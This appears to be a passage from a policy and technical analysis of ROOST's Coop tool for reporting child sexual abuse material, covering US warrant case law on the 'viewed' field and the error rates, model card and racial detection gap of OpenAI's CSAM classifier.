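### Should one flag open a user's whole account?

When a user is flagged even once, Coop gathers everything it can find from that user. ROOST's reason is that this produces a single report that is more useful to investigators. Another good reason is that a person who shares a known image may also have new images of a child nobody has identified.

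But the flag may be wrong. A user's report can reach the NCMEC queue without a hash match or classifier score, so a false accusation could lead a reviewer to look through an innocent person's photos, some of which may be private on a chat app. If the reviewer then files a report in a case involving messages, Coop also sends NCMEC the conversations, including what other people wrote.

Coop limits access to administrators, moderator managers and child safety moderators, and it runs on the platform's own servers. This reduces the number of people and companies that see the files, but not how much the reviewer sees. A self-hosted Coop can still send data to outside services. The diagram shows it checking content with OpenAI's service, although ROOST says all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems.

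A reasonable compromise would be for a reviewer to confirm the flagged file before Coop gathers the rest. Platforms can already do this for classifier results by using the preliminary queue. For users' reports, they would have to send the report to Coop without marking it as CSAM, which would also delay genuine reports.

### The "viewed" field and police warrants

Coop's reports to NCMEC include whether the platform's staff viewed each file. In the United States, this can affect whether police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Police may generally repeat a search that a company has already done, but they need a warrant to search further.

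In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google reported four email attachments that its software had matched to known abuse images, without an employee opening them. An investigator then opened the files without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that this went beyond Google's search and violated the Fourth Amendment. The Fifth Circuit in United States v. Reddick (2018) and the Sixth in United States v. Miller (2020), however, had allowed police to open files without a warrant after a hash match. In United States v. Maher (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that a match alone did not justify opening a file without a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

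If a platform truthfully reports that a reviewer viewed the file, police should therefore not need a warrant just to open it. ROOST gives this field's value as "true" and does not describe a check that the reviewer unblurred the file. A reviewer using keyboard shortcuts to work through hundreds of images might classify a few without looking at them properly. If the field were wrong, police could open a file without the warrant they needed, and a defence lawyer could challenge the evidence. Coop could reduce this risk by recording which files the reviewer unblurred and filling in the field from that record.

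Coop also reports that staff viewed each file's EXIF data, the hidden information that can include when and where someone took a photo. ROOST's description of the review screen does not mention showing this data, so this statement may be harder to defend.

The warrant question affects a minority of reports, since 77% of those in 2025 concerned users outside the United States. Police can also apply for a warrant based on a hash match. But that takes time, and some cases cannot wait. NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports in 2025 because a child seemed to be in immediate danger or the case was otherwise urgent.

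### ROOST's plans and Coop's recognition

ROOST's roadmap for the second half of 2026 lists safeguards for the NCMEC queue as current work. Next, ROOST plans to ensure that reports are complete and that follow-up reports stay linked to the originals. It also wants continuous tests so that a software change cannot silently remove data NCMEC requires. Its plans for hash banks include letting reviewers send files they have checked to destinations the company has verified, with clear limits on permissions.

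Some of this depends on money and staff, and in May 2026 ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. Its roadmap then also included support for a data format from INHOPE, an international network of abuse hotlines. That support would have helped platforms outside the United States, but the later roadmap does not list it.

ROOST has ruled out building age-verification or identity technology for now, because other teams already work on it. It is also not building tools for platforms' users, including forms for reporting abuse. A platform must therefore provide its own form if it wants users' reports to reach Coop.

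On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry, which helps governments, UN agencies and funders find open technology. The alliance reviewed Coop against nine indicators covering matters such as licensing, ownership, documentation, privacy and avoiding harm by design. The status lasts one year before a reassessment, according to the alliance's *DPG Registry*. The listing gives platforms some assurance that Coop is open and documented, but ROOST's summary of the standard does not mention any test of how well the software detects abuse.

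## April to November 2026: classifiers for new images and the evidence on how well they work

Hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued, and offenders keep making new ones. ROOST links the growth in new images to generative AI and to crimes such as sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share a victim's intimate images. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC now offers a list of hashes for AI-generated CSAM, but someone has to find each image before its hash can be added. Finding new images also matters more for rescuing children, because the child in a recent photograph is more likely to be in danger now.

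Classifiers can flag new images of child sexual abuse, but for years their makers published almost nothing about error rates. In April 2026, ROOST's leaders publicly called for makers to publish more. In November, OpenAI released a free classifier with figures on its errors, including some unfavorable ones.

### Two designs

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier for novel CSAM. A developer can train a model directly on abuse images that a body such as NCMEC or the IWF has confirmed, or combine two models that need no abuse images for training, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age. The combined models form a proxy system, which flags a picture if it seems to show a naked person under 18.

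Proxy systems make predictable errors. The age model may fail if the child's face is out of the frame, and the nudity model may find nothing if the child is clothed but posed sexually. A parent's photo of a toddler in the bath may be flagged because it contains both nudity and a child. Models trained on confirmed CSAM can pick up other signs of abuse, but few developers can lawfully access the training images. François and colleagues think these models detect a broader range of abuse than proxy systems do, but they give no figures for either design. They add that an engineer choosing a tool usually cannot find out which design the vendor uses.

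### The suppliers and Coop's connections

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for novel CSAM. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API account for the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclose using. Thorn sells its image and video classifier as Safer Predict, and a larger package, Safer Enterprise, adds hash matching.

In 2024 Thorn and the moderation company Hive launched a model trained on real abuse images. Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, told Ars Technica (*Child safety org launches AI model*, 2024) that extensive testing had substantially reduced its errors, but he would not share the figures. He said platforms would not want a tool if "99 out of a hundred things the tool is flagging aren't correct", which is a very low standard.

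Coop connects to Google's API and, since November, to OpenAI's classifier. Kyodo's system also uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which is a different product from the classifier. The API's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI warns developers that it is not a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

None of the dedicated classifiers is an open model. Google and OpenAI run theirs on their own servers, so a platform has to send them the images it wants checked, whereas HMA does its matching on the platform's own machines. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* describes a version of its classifier that customers can host themselves, but it is a commercial product.

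ROOST promotes safety models that anyone can download. Its model community includes Shieldstral, a small model from the French company Mistral that classifies text and images. ROOST also worked with OpenAI to release gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a policy the user writes. These general models are unlikely to replace a dedicated CSAM classifier. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model.

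Publishing a CSAM classifier's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would also be risky, because an offender with a private copy could keep altering an image until the classifier stopped flagging it. The platforms that pleaded with ROOST for an openly licensed classifier therefore still don't have one. They can now use OpenAI's for free, but they cannot inspect or change it.

### The argument for model cards

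A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, training data, measured performance and known weaknesses. Mitchell, who co-wrote the April article, proposed model cards in 2019 with Timnit Gebru and others. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them, and most now have some documentation of this kind. But François and colleagues found no comparable standard in child safety.

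They blame the market for the lack of published performance results. Where hundreds of models compete, developers prefer those whose performance they can check. Child safety has few sellers and few buyers, and changing supplier is expensive, so a vendor loses little by not publishing results. The authors report from experience that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. They give no figure for this, but it fits what ROOST's interviews found before the launch.

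The authors answer two objections. The first is that publishing a classifier's weaknesses would help offenders evade it. They reply that cybersecurity specialists broadly agree that relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good, and that a platform should have several layers of defence so that the others still work if one fails. The comparison with cybersecurity is imperfect because a software company can often fix a published flaw in days, while a classifier's weakness may last until its developer finds new training data. The level of detail published matters more. Average recall for each age group would be of little use to an offender, but a list of edits that defeat the classifier would be very useful.

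The other objection is that no shared benchmark exists. Most organisations cannot lawfully hold the test images, labelling them requires experts, and the material keeps changing. The first company to publish its results would also look bad next to competitors that had published nothing, so every company waits. François and colleagues suggest that developers start by publishing the tests they have, even imperfect ones.

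For the longer term, they propose a closed test server. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would hold a set of verified images, and developers would submit their models to the server. It would run each model and return only the scores, broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin. Developers would never handle the images, and buyers could compare products on the same test.

This seems the better of the two proposals, but NCMEC also helps developers with training data, so it would have to keep the test images out of that data or the scores would be too high. Vendors would also need a reason to take part. The UK government funded five prototype tools for detecting abuse in encrypted messaging and had a national research centre, REPHRAIN, evaluate them all. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes the result as the first independent, public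 evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. Receiving public money presumably made those developers more willing to cooperate, but Thorn and Google are under no such pressure.

The article's weakest claim is that a lack of technical transparency has halted a number of child-safety programmes in the EU. François and colleagues name none of these programmes. They published on 2 April 2026, a day before the EU's temporary exemption for voluntary scanning expired. The loss of that exemption gave companies a much more direct reason to stop, and Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources* also says that a "legal gap" is putting detection at risk in Europe. It is plausible that lawmakers were less willing to extend the exemption because they could not tell how well the tools worked, but the article offers no evidence for this.

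### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI announced its classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier worked with Coop from the first day. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate it. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the partnership let OpenAI train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases. This suggests that the classifier learned from confirmed CSAM and is not a proxy system.

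The classifier also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier to do so, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The signal could help a reviewer decide whether to add the "generativeAi" label to a report. Reviewers should treat it as a hint, because investigators might stop looking for a real child if a photo of that child is wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

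Organisations have to apply, and OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop provides software for both, which removes one of the obstacles that kept small platforms from getting Google's classifier. ROOST points out that a platform can now detect, review and report CSAM using only free tools, though it still has to pay for servers and reviewers. The NCMEC requirement may be awkward for platforms outside the United States that report to a national hotline.

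OpenAI has asked both ROOST and the Tech Coalition to help share access to its classifier. The coalition already does something similar for PhotoDNA, but it can give companies the PhotoDNA code itself. OpenAI's classifier stays on OpenAI's servers, so the coalition will presumably find suitable companies and help them apply. It has some experience of this from *Initiate 2026*, its hackathon for child-safety engineers, where OpenAI helped other companies try out its Moderation API and gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI has also begun to take part in Lantern, the coalition's signal-sharing programme.

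The main accuracy result is an estimate based on images that users uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right.

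The comparison shows that reviewers would have less to look at, but not how much abuse either tool misses. If the old tool missed half of the abusive images, the new one does too. The old tool may have been Thorn's, since OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes running Thorn's classifier on uploads, but OpenAI also uses its own models.

### Why most flags can still be wrong

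Precision may still be low after it doubles. A hypothetical classifier that finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones would have a precision of about 26% at Microsoft's estimate of 400 abusive images per million uploads. On a platform with only 100 abusive images per million, it would find 90 of them and still wrongly flag about 1,000 innocent images, a precision of about 8%.

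The table below keeps the recall and the false-alarm rate the same and changes only the number of abusive images.

| Abusive images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,300 | 1,170 | 999 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

The second row is close to the share of files that matched in the IWF's Image Intercept service in 2025. The last row resembles a test set in which half the images are abusive. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% precision on such a test, and a customer with ordinary uploads could find that more than nine in ten flags were wrong. According to ROOST, OpenAI's model card explains why precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

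If the classifier in the first row improved as much as OpenAI's did, it would make about 567 flags instead of 1,090, and 90 would still be right. Reviewers would look at about 480 innocent images instead of 1,000, which would protect many users' privacy. But about five in six flags would still be wrong, so a platform that banned users automatically would mostly be banning innocent people.

### The partners' results

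Newsroom America reports figures from three companies that tested the classifier early. At fal, which runs image-generating models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. This precision is much higher than the 8% in the example. One likely reason is that fal counted only the flags with high scores. Abuse may also make up a larger share of the images at fal than on an ordinary photo-sharing site. Some of the other 28% may have been CSAM that was already known. The figure doesn't measure how many abusive images received low scores and got through.

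SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall figure may not hold for photographs. Judging the classifier also requires its false-alarm rate, because a classifier that flagged every drawing or animation would have 100% recall.

At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This share depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier, so it is the least informative of the three figures. OpenAI published all three in its announcement, and it would have had little reason to include a partner with poor results.

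### Which children the classifier misses

OpenAI (2026) published the model card on the same day as the classifier. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. It covers photographs and AI-generated images, and breaks the results down by age, race and sex.

In the most worrying result, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the abusive images in the Black-tagged group, two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed in the others.

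Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 23 percentage points. Even if only 100 test images had carried the tag, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. The cause could still be something other than skin colour, such as differences in the children's ages or picture quality. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the test images may not be typical of real abuse, and that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

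A platform can do little about the gap by itself. It could flag images at a lower score, which would catch more abuse of Black children but also cause more false alarms among all users. Its reviewers won't notice the problem, because they see only what the classifier flags. Coop may help slightly, since a reviewer who gets one flagged image can also see everything else the user has posted. If the classifier misses the only abusive image in an account, the platform has to rely on a user's report.

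Other classifiers may be no better. Claudia Peersman and colleagues at the University of Bristol found that existing CSAM detection tools often perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*. Thorn and Google have published no model cards, so a platform cannot tell whether switching to either company's classifier would protect Black children better.

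OpenAI also reports that its classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and it has not tested the classifier on video. HMA's matching is also weakest on video, so a platform that relies on HMA and OpenAI's classifier has little protection against abusive videos. Google's API classifies video.

### Who is checking the results

Much of the public praise for OpenAI's model card comes from people with ties to the project. OpenAI is a founding partner of ROOST, and the two organisations worked together to connect the classifier to Coop. François and Shen, ROOST's president and its head of product, co-wrote the article that reported the racial gap. Two of their three co-authors, Mitchell and Matias, had signed the April call for model cards. To their credit, the five writers gave prominence to the least flattering number in the card. But nobody outside OpenAI, its early partners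 and people close to ROOST appears to have published an assessment of the classifier.

OpenAI's model card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. On 10 November, six days before the release, ROOST announced a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first scientific fellow, leads the study. She plans to assess where detection tools perform poorly and to produce a practical guide to evaluating them. ROOST's summary doesn't specify which tools the study will cover or whether anyone will run them on real abuse images. No results had appeared by early December.

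Portnoff was Thorn's vice president of data science when it launched the classifier with Hive, so she knows the subject unusually well. But she may also be judging a product she helped to build, alongside one from OpenAI, a founding partner of ROOST, which appointed her. ROOST describes the research as independent. Publishing the test methods and reporting results for Thorn's and OpenAI's tools on the same terms would make its independence easier to believe. Portnoff could write a useful guide without new tests, but to compare the tools' accuracy she would need help from NCMEC, a police force or another body that can legally hold the images.
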